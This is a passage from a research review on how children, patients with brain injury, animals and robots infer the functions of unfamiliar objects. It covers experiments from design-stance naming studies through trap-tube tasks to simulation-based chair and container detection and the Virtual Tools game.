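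Defeyter and colleagues later found the same split with the fish catcher, but only when a single person used it for bottles. When everyone did, four- and six-year-olds no longer preferred Jack's purpose even for the name. This makes sense if names depend on convention in a way that functions don't. A chair's shape limits what people can do with it, but doesn't determine what they call it.

Kemler Nelson and her students tested whether children reason about design by studying how they name broken objects. To most people, a corkscrew with a snapped screw is still a corkscrew, but the name fits less well if someone deliberately built the object so that it could not pull corks. In *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions* (Kemler Nelson, Holt and Egan, 2004), children aged two to four saw versions of familiar objects that did not work. Some had visible damage, while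 others had extra features that looked deliberate. The children were more likely to use the familiar name for the damaged ones, although nobody had told them how either kind came about.

The results with unfamiliar objects are much weaker. *How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris, 2002) reports that adults and ten-year-olds spontaneously gave the name of a new kind of object to broken examples more often than to ones that were useless by design, but younger children did not. When asked about the designer's intention, six-year-olds often worked it out and then took it into account in naming. Four-year-olds made the distinction only with familiar kinds. Defeyter and colleagues point out that children may have experience with the familiar kinds. A child who has heard people talk about broken cups can call one a cup without reasoning about its design.

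Another objection to most of the other evidence for an early design stance is that it never pits the maker against another person who has a purpose for the object. In a 2006 experiment by Vikram Jaswal, children who heard the maker of a key-like object call it a spoon judged its function by that name. Children who heard the name from someone who had merely found the object went by its appearance. This shows that makers have some authority, but only over someone with no purpose of their own for the object. The persistent questions that Asher and Kemler Nelson recorded show that children expect an object's function and structure to fit together, but children could expect this without thinking about a designer.

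Truxaw and colleagues ran their experiment to settle a dispute of this kind. Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) had found that children overcame the shape bias when they heard what objects were made for, but not when they heard only what the objects could do. However, only the children who heard about design had also heard an explicit comparison of the objects' shapes and functions. When Truxaw and colleagues gave every group the comparison, hearing about design made no detectable difference, as the last column of their table shows, so it was the comparison that had helped children overcome the bias.

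There is reasonable evidence that children take a maker's intention into account before age five when the object is familiar. The evidence favours a later age for unfamiliar objects, and even six-year-olds may need a prompt. A three-year-old who could tell what an invented object could do therefore probably relied on comparison with known objects, associations between parts and uses, or causal reasoning, rather than on the maker's intention.

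### One demonstration

Even before children adopt the design stance, they do not treat a tool as suitable for every task it could perform. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, showed 48 children aged two to four a pair of odd-looking tools with identical ends. The experimenter put one tool into a slot on a box, and a light came on. The child put the other tool into a similar slot on another box, which only held the tool. The experimenter also held the two ends together to show that they were the same size.

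The children chose between the tools eight times over two sessions, one to three days apart. When the task was to turn on the light, they took the demonstrated tool in 77 to 86 percent of trials, depending on age. When the task was to crush a cracker, which either tool could do, they took it in only 23 to 34 percent. Even two-year-olds behaved as if the demonstrated tool was for lights and therefore not for crackers. The children usually went back to that tool when they needed the light, so a general preference for new things cannot explain this.

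In an earlier experiment with eight questions in a row, four- and five-year-olds preferred the demonstrated tool for its original job even when it was harder to reach. But they also chose it about half the time for a different task, involving crackers, while adults did so on only 13 percent of trials. Children therefore avoid using a tool for other jobs less consistently than they prefer it for its original one. Casler and Kelemen suspect that the repeated questioning made the children doubt their answers.

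These tools were invented for the test, and the children quickly learned a function for them. They did not infer it from the tools' structure, since both tools were equally suited to both jobs. Seeing someone use an object once can determine what a child thinks it is for, so a test of function inference has to rule out any earlier sight of the object in use, including films or photographs that show it in someone's hands.

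### Seeing another use

Knowing what an object is normally used for can also make it harder to see other uses, an effect psychologists call functional fixedness. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, adults had to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to use the box as a shelf. People found it less often, and more slowly, when the box was full of tacks than when it was empty.

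German and Defeyter turned this into a problem for 60 children aged five to seven. Bobo the bear wants to reach a toy lion on a shelf, but his tower of building blocks is too short unless it stands on an upturned box. For half of the children, Bobo's things were inside the box at the start, and for the other half they lay beside it. Among the children who solved the problem with the full box, five-year-olds took 45 seconds on average and seven-year-olds took 115. With the empty box, seven-year-olds were faster, taking 29 seconds while five-year-olds took 56.

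These averages are uncertain because each group had only ten children and only some of them solved the problem. But the researchers report a clear result from repeating the experiment with 100 children. About 65 percent of five-year-olds used the box whether or not it was full. Among seven-year-olds, 89 percent used it when it was empty and only 18 percent when it was full.

One explanation is that older children have seen more boxes with things in them. *Acquiring an understanding of design* (Defeyter and German, 2003) tested this by repeating the procedure with objects that nobody had seen before. The new problem was to push a toy out of a transparent tube, and only one of the available objects was both long and thin enough. This was a pencil or a straw in the familiar version, and a plastic rod that lit up a special cup or one that made a music box sound in the unfamiliar version. Each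 version had 120 children, with 20 of each age in each condition. The percentages are of children who chose the right object first.

| Objects and condition | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, usual use shown | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Familiar, usual use not shown | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| New, their use shown | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| New, their use not shown | 75 | 95 | 80 |

Six- and seven-year-olds did badly with rods they had first seen a minute earlier, so years of habit cannot explain their difficulty. Defeyter and German conclude that children of this age have started to treat an object's intended purpose as central to what it is, so a demonstration of that purpose makes other uses harder to think of. The effect of the demonstration is convincing, but the explanation goes a little further than the evidence, because the experimenter said that a character called Zig *uses* the rods to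 make light or music, not that anybody had made them for that.

Habit may still cause fixedness in other cases. A Macmillan textbook describes a 2007 experiment by Barrett, Davis and Needham in which infants of 12 and 18 months used a new tool to turn on a light but failed to use a spoon in the same unusual way. Children this young presumably have no idea of design, but they have had plenty of practice with spoons. So not all younger children share five-year-olds' immunity to fixedness.

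That immunity can also be reconciled with the behavior of the two-year-olds who wouldn't crush a cracker with the light tool. Those children had another tool that worked just as well, so they lost nothing by avoiding the first one. In the tube problem, only one object would work. A child may prefer to keep a tool for one purpose but still see other uses for it when necessary.

Tests in which children list uses for objects support the same conclusion. Defeyter, Avons and German asked five- and seven-year-olds for uses of a brick, a paperclip, a barrel and a blanket. The younger children gave an average of 2.85 uses unrelated to the object's usual purpose, and the older children gave 1.25. Giving an example of an unusual use, such as holding a door open with a brick, did not help the older children, who then averaged 0.80 compared with 3.25 for the younger children.

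The seven-year-olds thought of more uses for invented objects of unknown purpose. If an adult first demonstrated what Billy had made the object for, the five-year-olds again gave more unrelated uses. Which age group gives more uses therefore depends on whether the children know what the object is for. A test with bricks and paperclips, at the second step of the novelty scale, could easily mislead a researcher about who is better at inferring the functions of unfamiliar objects.

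### Choosing a hook and making one

In the experiments so far, children had to work out what a given object could do. Someone making a tool has to do the reverse and find a structure that would do a given job. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, adapted a task from research on crows. A sticker sits in a small bucket with a handle at the bottom of a tall, clear tube. To lift the bucket out, the child has to bend a straight pipe cleaner into a hook.

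Children aged four to seven chose a ready-made hook when experimenters offered one, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make their own. According to the website Cognition and Culture, just over half of the eight-year-olds and 80 percent of the ten-year-olds in that study succeeded in making a hook. The materials were familiar, so the task belongs at the second step of the novelty scale.

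The failures are surprising because bending a pipe cleaner is easy, and children readily do it once they have watched someone else. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, list the explanations that researchers have tried. Children still fail after playing with the materials, after practising bending, and after being told that they should try to make something. Indigenous children in South Africa, Australia and the Congo have similar difficulty, so growing up with ready-made tools is probably not the cause. Researchers have also looked for a link with general mental abilities, but *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* reports that neither children's fluency in generating ideas nor their executive function (control over attention and impulses) predicted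 success.

According to the University of Birmingham, Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017) found that children who had first used a ready-made hook were significantly more likely to make one afterwards. This suggests that the hard part is thinking of a hook. The difficulty also seems to depend on age. In *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014), older children had trouble thinking of the parts of the solution but could combine them, whereas younger children could not combine the parts even when the experimenters supplied them.

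That account fits what Allen and colleagues proposed about adults in their computer game. People can mentally simulate whether a hook would lift a bucket, but they first have to think of the hook. On this view, a five-year-old could have an adequate idea of how hooks work and still not think to bend a straight pipe cleaner into one. Failing the task therefore doesn't show that the child has no causal understanding. Choosing the hook also requires little causal understanding, since a child may have seen hooks catch on handles many times.

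Colbourne and colleagues suspect that children have particular difficulty imagining new spatial relations between objects. They tested this with a puzzle box and 98 children in groups aged about five, seven and nine. The child had to open a gate with a wooden rod and knock out a prize with a straw, but didn't have to make anything. In one version the gate stayed open by itself, so the child could use the tools one after the other. In the other version the child had to hold the gate open with the rod while using the straw.

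In the easier version, 16 percent of five-year-olds, 60 percent of seven-year-olds and 77 percent of nine-year-olds succeeded. In the version with both tools at once, the figures were 0, 34 and 43 percent. After a demonstration, all but three of the children who had failed could do it, although many of the youngest needed a hint or some help. So the difficulty isn't limited to making tools. The box was new to the children, but rods and straws are familiar objects.

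Another recent study shows that counting every child who gets the reward as a success can make children seem much better toolmakers than they are. Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It's not who you know*, gave the hook task to 256 children aged 7 to 11, mostly in the north-east of England. While 82 percent got the sticker, only 140 children, or 55 percent, did so by bending the pipe cleaner into a hook. Sixty dragged the bucket up with the unbent pipe cleaner, and ten found some other way. Older children were more likely to succeed, and more likely to use a hook when they did. The 55 percent is close to what one would expect from earlier research, in which Colbourne and colleagues estimate that half of children solve the wire version at about nine and a half.

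Children do better when a suitable tool is already there. If a stick is already long enough, for example, they have less to imagine. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* (Neldner, Reindl and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that children spontaneously invented 11 of 12 ways that wild apes use tools to get food.

### What the children already knew

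Children's success with an invented object such as a Bif can't come from remembering the object or having heard at home what it is for. Defeyter and German quote the psychologist Ann Brown's remark that with new objects "children are equated for knowledge by their lack of it". The remark applies to the object as a whole, but children already know something about its parts. Five-year-olds have spent most of their lives poking things with sticks and dropping things into containers, and a Bif is recognisably two pieces of wood in the shape of a T. A child who had seen a rolling pin would not need much causal reasoning to suggest rolling out dough with it.

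The experiments with two functions for one object provide stronger evidence than the others. Children who had practised different functions gave different answers about the same test objects, so they were not simply choosing whatever looked most like the original. But the part that performed each function was visible, so a child could have learned to associate the part with its function and then found it on a new object without considering how it worked.

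To rule this out, an experimenter could keep all the parts and change how they fit together, as in Ana's tool with the moved pin. Children would then have to say what the rearranged object does before anyone shows them and before they can try it. The two-year-olds who discovered functions without help come closest to this in one respect, but they had the objects in their hands. A record of their first attempts might show whether they already expected something to happen.

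## Studies of brain injury and of animals

A healthy person who picks the right tool may have remembered its use or worked it out, and the experiments with children could only partly distinguish the two. Brain injury can separate these abilities, because some patients no longer know what a corkscrew is for but can still see that a hook would lift something by a ring. Studies of animals rule out help from tool names and written labels, although the animals may have plenty of experience with sticks.

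### The Novel Tools test

Damage to the left half of the brain can cause apraxia, a difficulty with skilled actions that weakness or paralysis does not explain. Some patients with apraxia misuse everyday tools. Goldenberg and Hagmann (1998), in *Tool Use and Mechanical Problem-Solving in Apraxia*, reasoned that people can know how to use a tool either by retrieving instructions from memory or by inferring its function from its structure. To test inference alone, they needed tools that were unfamiliar to everyone tested.

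In their Novel Tools test, the patient sees a wooden cylinder with a metal or wooden part attached to it, and three specially made tools. Only one tool is suitable for lifting the cylinder. *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance in left hemisphere stroke*, which used the same test, gives the example of a hook that fits into an eye on the cylinder. The patient chooses a tool and tries to lift the cylinder with it.

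The tools belong at the fourth step of the novelty scale because they did not exist before the test, though their hooks and eyes are familiar parts. The patient knows the goal from the start, so the test measures whether the patient can recognize an affordance (whether this tool could lift this cylinder), not what a maker had in mind. Someone could probably solve some of the trials by matching shapes, as in a jigsaw puzzle, with little idea of the forces involved.

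Goldenberg and Hagmann tested 42 patients with left-sided brain damage and aphasia (a language impairment), 22 with right-sided damage and 22 controls. They also asked everyone to mime using familiar tools, to measure how well they remembered the instructions for use, and then to use the same tools. Only the patients with left-sided damage did worse than the controls on every test. Those with right-sided damage had trouble using the novel tools but not choosing them, so a person can recognize which tool would work and still handle it badly.

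Among the patients with left-sided damage, those who mimed poorly also tended to choose novel tools poorly. But some individuals failed one of these tests and scored normally on the other, and only patients who failed both made errors when they used real, familiar tools. One explanation is that either memory or mechanical problem solving is enough to use a familiar tool such as a hammer. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* (Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 36 papers and reported a pattern that fits this explanation. Miming was the hardest task for patients with left-sided damage, and using real tools was the easiest.

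### Knowing what an object is for

*What and How* (Hodges, Spatt and Patterson, 1999) compared three patients. Two had semantic dementia, a disease in which the temporal lobes shrink and people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. The third had corticobasal degeneration, which had affected the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain.

| Patients | Knowledge of what familiar objects are for | Novel tools |
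|---|---|---|
| Two with semantic dementia | Impaired | Flawless |
| One with corticobasal degeneration | Nearly normal | Poor choice of tools |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If Hodges and colleagues had tested only the patients with semantic dementia, the results could have been explained by the novel tools being the easier task. The third patient makes that explanation unlikely, because the novel tools were harder for this patient. A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks do not depend on a single ability. It is weaker evidence that the brain has a separate system for each task, because every task draws on many abilities, and damage to any ability that only one of the tasks requires would produce the same pattern. Someone who can't control their hands, for example, may fail to lift a cylinder but do well on a picture test about what objects are for.

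Corticobasal degeneration also impairs movement, so a patient's failure with tools may not reflect poor reasoning. *Tool use disorders in neurodegenerative diseases* found the same opposite patterns in larger groups, with 16 patients with semantic dementia and seven with corticobasal syndrome, but could not separate poor reasoning from poor movement in the second group. A later review, *Physical understanding in neurodegenerative diseases* (2022), concludes that these patients probably fail because of their movement problems and still understand the physics. That explains poor use of a tool better than a poor choice of tool, and the patient in the 1999 study chose badly, but this half of the double dissociation is now in doubt.

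The other half has held up, and it matters more for function inference. People who have lost much of their knowledge of familiar objects can still work out which novel tool will do a job, so they cannot be relying on recognizing the tool or remembering facts about its kind. However, they may still associate hooks with catching things.

The same patients do much worse with real objects. Hodges and colleagues' patients tried to deduce what everyday objects were for, and were sometimes right but often wrong. One would expect such mixed results if an object's structure fits several purposes, as a coin's does. A person with good mechanical sense and no memory of corkscrews might reasonably take one for a drill. *When objects lose their meaning* reports that patients who were good at mechanical problem solving hardly seemed to use that skill on real objects. In the larger study, however, patients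 with semantic dementia did better when they had only one tool and the object it goes with, perhaps because they had less to guess.

### Reasoning or stored movements

François Osiurak and others propose that the patients with left-sided damage lose an ability they call technical reasoning. *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area* (Osiurak, Federico and colleagues, 2025) describes how this ability works. People pick up mechanical knowledge by handling things, mostly without being able to put it into words. When they face a problem, they combine this knowledge with the goal and the available objects to mentally simulate a mechanical action, such as a hook pulling on a ring. They work out how to move their hands only after this simulation. If this account is right, people use something very like a world model whenever they use a tool.

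According to the rival account, the brain stores a movement for each familiar tool, such as the swing that goes with a hammer, and apraxia is the loss of these stored movements. Osiurak (2013) calls this the manipulation knowledge hypothesis and argues against it in *Apraxia of tool use is not a matter of affordances*. The main objection, stated in a commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects of tool use*, is that a novel tool has no stored movement. If patients had lost only stored movements, they should still be able to choose the right novel tool, but many can't.

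The objection is strong but not decisive. A single stroke can destroy neighbouring areas that do different jobs, so patients may lose both abilities even if the two are separate. Supporters of the rival account have also tried to explain how stored movements could be extended to new tools.

*Facilitation of Function and Manipulation Knowledge of Tools Using Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes an earlier magnetic stimulation study in which stimulating the temporal lobe affected judgments about what tools are for, while stimulating the parietal lobe affected judgments about how people handle them. The paper's own experiment, which used a weak electric current, only partly repeated this result. Temporal stimulation helped with both kinds of judgment, and the parietal effect appeared only in an exploratory analysis. Both studies used only familiar tools, so neither provides much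 evidence about how people choose a novel one.

The 2025 study used brain scans to look for technical reasoning. In one experiment, 34 adults worked out how to move a red cube inside a glass box on a screen, and then chose between two tools. The tools were invented for the test, but they were no longer quite new to the participants, who had learned about the five possible tools beforehand. Another 35 adults solved physical puzzles without tools, chose endings for comic strips, which required some physical understanding, and completed abstract patterns. A small area of the left parietal lobe, called PF, was more active during all the physical tasks than during easier comparison tasks. It was not more active during the abstract pattern task than during its comparison task, although the pattern task was also the harder of the two.

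This suggests that area PF does more than store the movements for familiar tools. But Osiurak and colleagues acknowledge that it is also active in many tasks that involve no physical reasoning, such as language tasks, and that even a picture of a boat or a cannon might make people imagine handling something. They also leave open whether the area supports simulation or learned associations, the distinction that matters most for claims about world models.

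Brain scans cannot show whether people need an area for a task. Seifert, Gulde and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of left ventro-dorsal stream stimulation on novel tool use*, tested this by sending brief magnetic pulses into the brains of 37 healthy adults as they planned which novel tool to use. The pulses went to one of two areas on the left side, one of them in the same part of the parietal lobe as PF. The adults scored 0.88 to 0.89 out of 1 for choosing a tool, whether the pulses were real or fake. Real pulses changed their movements only slightly. For example, when early pulses went to the parietal area, the hand travelled about 43 cm to reach the tool instead of 40. Three pulses may have been too few to disrupt a choice, or people may have compensated, as Seifert and colleagues suggest. The evidence that people need this part of the brain to choose a novel tool therefore still comes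 mainly from patients.

### The trap tube

Animals cannot say what a tool is for, so researchers infer what animals understand from their behavior. One of the best-known tests is the trap tube, which Visalberghi and Limongelli used with capuchin monkeys in 1994. A piece of food lies in a clear horizontal tube, next to a trap in the middle. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. The animals are usually familiar with sticks but have not seen the apparatus before.

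*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) reports that only a minority of capuchins and chimpanzees solved the trap-tube task, even after dozens of attempts. Researchers then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything, but the successful animals still avoided it. Many researchers took this to mean that the animals had learned a rule about the trap's appearance and did not understand what it did. However, with the trap on top, the food comes out whichever way the animal pushes, so an animal that understood the trap would lose nothing by continuing to avoid it.

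Daniel Povinelli tested chimpanzees on this and many other problems for his book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). Fragaszy and Mangalam (2020), in *Folk Physics in the Twenty-first Century*, point out that a chimpanzee could always succeed by putting the stick into the end farther from the food, a rule that does not involve the trap. The one chimpanzee who took part in the most detailed version did this on all 31 trials in which the stick began outside the tube. But when the stick was already inside, she pushed it, even from the wrong end. Her behavior fits neither causal understanding nor consistent use of the rule. Povinelli concluded from the whole series of experiments that chimpanzees learn from what they can observe and do not form concepts of unobservable causes such as force.

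Later researchers suspected that the task was hard for reasons unrelated to traps. Mulcahy and Call, in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, note that apes had to push the food away from themselves, which primates find particularly difficult. Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, removed the stick. All eight of their chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. The researchers then gave 15 chimpanzees a new trap task, about half with a tool and half without. Chimpanzees did better without the tool, and better if they had previous experience with traps.

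The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about whether chimpanzees understand traps. The successes are not conclusive either, since an animal can learn a lot by trial and error in 100 attempts. Stronger evidence comes from one of the eight, which went on to solve two further tasks that shared no visual cue with the original. This is only one animal, but remembering what the first trap looked like would not have helped it.

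### Sorting tools by what they do

Chimpanzees might also treat tools as a class of objects, as people do. Gruber, Frick and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, showed six chimpanzees and a group of children aged 7 to 11 four objects wrapped in coloured tape. An experimenter used two of them, a hammer and a pizza slicer, to open a box, but only held the other two, a stick and a wedge, against it. The participants then played a matching game in which they had to find the object identical to a sample. In some trials there was no identical object, and they could match a tool with either the other tool or a non-tool, without being told which was right.

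Of the 63 children in the analysis, 25 said afterwards that they had matched by function. These children did so in about 13 of 16 trials on average, while the others did so in about eight, the number expected from guessing. Only one of the 25 was in the youngest group, the seven-year-olds.

Only three of the chimpanzees learned the matching game. One of them, Ai, matched by function in 75 of 128 trials, or 59 percent. A chimpanzee that was guessing would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of three guessing chimpanzees would do so is about 9 percent. Another was close to chance, and the third matched by function in only 30 percent of trials, often putting the dark green hammer with the black stick. Ai's result is a reason to test more chimpanzees, but it is weak evidence that they have a concept of tools. The experiment also provides little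 evidence about function inference, because the participants had seen what each object did. Most of the children already recognised the hammer or the pizza slicer, so for them these objects were at the first step of the novelty scale.

Habit can hide what chimpanzees are able to do with an object. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which wild chimpanzees from two communities in Uganda received a leafy stick near a hole containing honey. Those from a community that uses sticks dipped the stick into the honey, while those from the other community pulled off the leaves and used them as a sponge. The leafy stick could be used either way, so a chimpanzee that uses an object in one way may still be able to use it in another, as with children who show functional fixedness.

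### Changing the look and changing the mechanism

After an animal solves a problem, researchers can learn more by changing the problem's appearance but keeping its mechanism. In one problem, an animal chooses between two strings, each with food at the end, but one string has a gap in it. Seed, Hanus and Call describe how tamarin monkeys that had solved a version with cloth instead of string kept choosing correctly after most changes to the cloth's colour, shape and texture. Pigeons that had learned a similar task failed when the colour and shape changed, so they had probably memorised what the right answer looked like.

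The tamarins might have been following a simple visual rule, such as avoiding gaps. The opposite change, which keeps the appearance but removes the mechanism, can test this. In an experiment with six chimpanzees and six bonobos, researchers covered the middle of the strings with a lid and glued a broken and an unbroken piece of string on top, above the real ones. The gap on the lid still reliably showed which side to avoid, but it no longer affected the food. Eight of the apes solved the uncovered version, but none solved the covered one in 100 trials. If they had only been learning to avoid a gap, they should have solved both.

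The lid may have confused the apes in some other way, but children showed a similar difference. All the older children solved the uncovered version, but only three of six children aged six and a half solved the covered version when it came first. *Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem* (Mayer, Call and colleagues, 2014), which probably describes the same apes, also reports that nine capuchin monkeys did better when the visible strings really worked.

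Crows show the same preference for cues that have a physical effect. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, gave crows a tube of water with food floating out of reach. Stones are familiar to crows, but these birds had not used them as tools. They did not think of dropping stones into the tube to raise the water, but they quickly learned to do it and to choose objects that worked. Some threw away useless objects before seeing what effect they had. The crows did not learn to choose between objects when the objects' link with the food was arbitrary.

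In a test of function inference, the equivalent of the covered strings is a matched pair like Ana's tool with its pin moved.

In *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that such tests cannot settle the matter. They say every transfer test needs a new problem that is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that what the animal has perceived before cannot explain its success, and that nobody knows how to strike this balance. They conclude that reasoning about perceived relations could explain any result of such tests.

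This is a good objection to the claim that chimpanzees have explicit concepts of force or weight. It is weaker against the claim that they have a world model, because a chimpanzee could predict what will happen by tracking how solid things move and block one another, without any concept of force. Transfer tests can show how far such predictions extend, though not what concepts lie behind them.

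## Robots and simulated agents

Researchers can rarely be sure what a crow or chimpanzee encountered before a test. They usually know more about a robot, including what its designers built in, what data it learned from and which software component produced its answer. They can also remove a component and see what the robot can no longer do, whereas neurologists have to study whatever injuries their patients have.

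Function inference can be divided into thinking of a possible use for an object and checking whether the object would work. In the hook task, children seemed to have more trouble thinking of the hook than seeing that it would work. For many robots, the designers have thought of the possible uses in advance.

### Learning by acting

Stoytchev (2005), in *Behavior-Grounded Representation of Tool Affordances*, gave a robot arm five tools: a straight stick, an L-shaped stick, a T-shaped stick, and hooked versions of the last two. Wolfgang Köhler had given chimpanzees similar tools in the 1910s. For up to an hour per tool, the robot made movements picked at random from a short list, such as sliding the arm two or five inches to the left, and recorded where a hockey puck went.

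Each movement that shifted the puck became a row in a table, with the grasp, the movement, the puck's position before and after, how often the robot had used the movement, and how often the puck had gone in roughly the expected direction. Three successes in four uses meant a 75 percent chance of success. To bring the puck within reach, the robot looked up movements in the table and put them in sequence.

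In Andreas's ordering of world models, this is close to a look-up table. The robot told the tools apart by colour and recorded nothing about their shape, so a sixth tool would have needed its own hour of practice. Stoytchev points out that one advantage of learning this way is that the robot can correct the table if a piece breaks off a tool. To do so, it has to repeat its movements with the broken tool and notice that the results have changed.

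A robot that also records what objects look like can do better. Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, had a humanoid robot act on the objects around it and learn how actions, object features and effects depend on one another. In simplified form, the robot learned:

P(effect | action, object features)

This gives a prediction for an object the robot has never touched, provided that the robot has encountered its features before. Such a network can also be used in reverse, to find an action that would probably produce a desired effect. In a later chapter, *A computational model of object affordances*, Montesano and colleagues describe such knowledge as "an internal representation of the way the world functions" relative to the agent's own abilities. That is nearly this report's definition of a world model, but the network covers only the features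 and effects that its designers chose to record. An object can be new to the network only as an unfamiliar combination of familiar features, which is close to the first step of the novelty scale.

### Learning from labels

Other roboticists have used labelled examples instead of practice. Myers and colleagues (2015) used geometric features to detect the functional parts of tools, as Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019) note in *Is That a Chair?*. A later neural network, AffordanceNet, learned from 8,835 photographs covering ten kinds of object and nine affordances. It marks, for example, the region of a cup that can contain something. These systems associate parts with uses, and the association can fail when an object has the right parts but they don't fit together properly.

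Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, measured how well such labels carry over to new cases. Their system, A4D, uses a network that represents pictures and words as points in the same space. A4D draws a line between the point for an affordance, such as "movable", and the point for its opposite. If an object's picture lies more than halfway along the line towards "movable", A4D classifies the object as movable. Labelled pictures help it place the points more accurately.

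For affordances in its training data, A4D was right 94 percent of the time on familiar kinds of object and 86 percent on kinds missing from the labelled pictures. Its accuracy fell to about 60 percent for affordances outside the training data. Training on labelled affordances therefore generalized much better to new kinds of object than to new affordances. The new kinds of object were probably everyday things that were already in the underlying network's earlier training data, so they are at the first step of the scale.

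GPT-5.4, a multimodal model, scored 82 to 85 percent on the two sets of yes-or-no questions about new affordances, but a high score on these questions may not require much understanding. An older network was right only 18 percent of the time on one of the sets, so reversing all its answers would have given a score of 82 percent. This suggests that one answer was much more common than the other.

### Testing a use in simulation

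A robot can also check an affordance by simulating the relevant action. Wu and colleagues began with chairs, defining a chair as something that can stand stably on a flat surface so that a typical person can sit on it, off the ground and roughly upright. Their program takes a 3D model of an object in any orientation and tests it in four steps.

1. It drops the object onto a virtual floor from many starting angles and keeps the positions in which the object comes to rest.
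2. For each resting position, it drops a virtual body with jointed limbs onto the object 54 times, from 18 directions and three starting points.
3. It compares each resulting posture with a standard sitting posture. The joints must have suitable angles, the chest must be roughly upright and the thighs roughly level, and the body must touch the object in the right places at a reasonable height.
4. It selects the best resting position and gives it a score.

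The score is:

S = N × H² / (J × L)

Here N is the number of successful sittings, and H is their average height. J and L measure how far the joints and the body's segments are from the standard posture, so lower values are better. If the score is high enough, or there are enough successful sittings of adequate quality, the program classifies the object as a chair.

Wu and colleagues used only 30 chairs to set the standard posture and the thresholds, then tested the program on 300 computer models of household objects, including 100 from a chair collection. With the objects in random orientations, the program was right 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 and 86.3 percent for two neural networks trained on thousands of labelled models. When the objects stood upright, the networks scored 99.3 and 99.0 percent. So the simulation was most useful when the objects looked different from those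 in the networks' training data.

One of the "chairs" had no seat and another had only two legs. Both networks still classified these two objects as chairs, but the simulation rejected them because the virtual body could not sit on them. They are new examples of a familiar kind, at the first step of the scale, but each lacks a feature that people need to sit, so they are similar to one half of a matched pair.

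The simulation also made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't make. It classified a television stand as a chair because the virtual person could lean against an open cupboard door, and a radio because the virtual person could lean on the antenna. The program treats each object as a single rigid piece with roughly the density of wood, so the door can't swing and the antenna can't bend. It would presumably accept a chair made of wax too. The program also scales the virtual person to the size of the object, even though whether someone can sit on an object depends partly on their size, so only the limits on sitting height would stop it from accepting a doll's chair.

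Wu and Chirikjian (2020), in *Can I Pour into It?*, applied the same idea to containers, this time with a real robot. The robot scans an object from 24 positions with a depth camera and builds a three-dimensional model of it. The program then drops virtual sweets the size of M&M's over the whole object, tilts it by three degrees in each direction and shakes it gently sideways. Its measure of containment is the fraction of sweets that stay in:

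Ω = sweets retained / sweets dropped

If even one sweet stays in, the program classifies the object as an open container. It then simulates 24 ways of pouring from a cup, and the robot uses the best one.

The researchers calibrated the simulation with 11 objects and tested it on 130 others from 57 categories. Most were new examples of familiar kinds, but some, such as a candlestick that could hold sweets, were familiar objects put to a new use. Twenty people judged which ones were open containers. The program agreed with the majority on 125 of the 130. It wrongly accepted the other five, including a spoon that two of five people had also called a container. Every true container scored higher than every other object, so a slightly stricter threshold would have produced a perfect result.

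The robot poured sweets into 54 of the 55 containers without spilling any. It failed with a vase that had a narrow opening, because the scan showed the opening as a shallow dent. On 51 objects of kinds that AffordanceNet had learned, both methods identified every container correctly, but pouring guided by AffordanceNet succeeded in only 19 of 23 cases, or 21 when it also used the robot's scan.

Both programs can test an unfamiliar object without knowing its name. Later work, including *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2021) and *Prepare the Chair for the Bear!* (2023), extended the sitting simulation to robots handling unfamiliar chairs. But a person has to specify each function and write a simulation for it. The programs could determine that Ana's nutcracker is not a chair and would not hold many sweets, but not what it is for.

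### The Virtual Tools game

Testing one proposed use of an object is much easier than finding a good use among thousands. The computer game by Allen and colleagues requires both. Players place one of three unfamiliar shapes so that a red object reaches a green area, and each level allows a huge number of placements. In the main experiment, each player attempted 14 of 20 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. Across levels, the proportion of players who succeeded ranged from 31 to 100 percent, and the average number of attempts ranged from 1.5 to 9.4.

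The researchers' model of how people play is called Sample, Simulate, Update, after its three parts.

In the sampling step, the model chooses a movable object in the scene and a position above or below it for a tool. This rule excludes many placements that could not affect anything. The model is equally likely to choose any of the three tools, because their shapes are new.

*Simulate.* For each placement it considers, the model runs four simulations of what would happen, with some random error in how objects collide. It then calculates a reward:

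reward = 1 − (closest distance with the tool / closest distance without it)

"Closest distance" means how near the red object gets to the green area, averaged over the four simulations. If the red object would stop 10 cm away without a tool but would get within 2 cm with one, the reward is 0.8. If the reward is high enough, the model tries the placement in the actual game. If it has considered more than five placements without finding a good enough one, it tries the best one so far.

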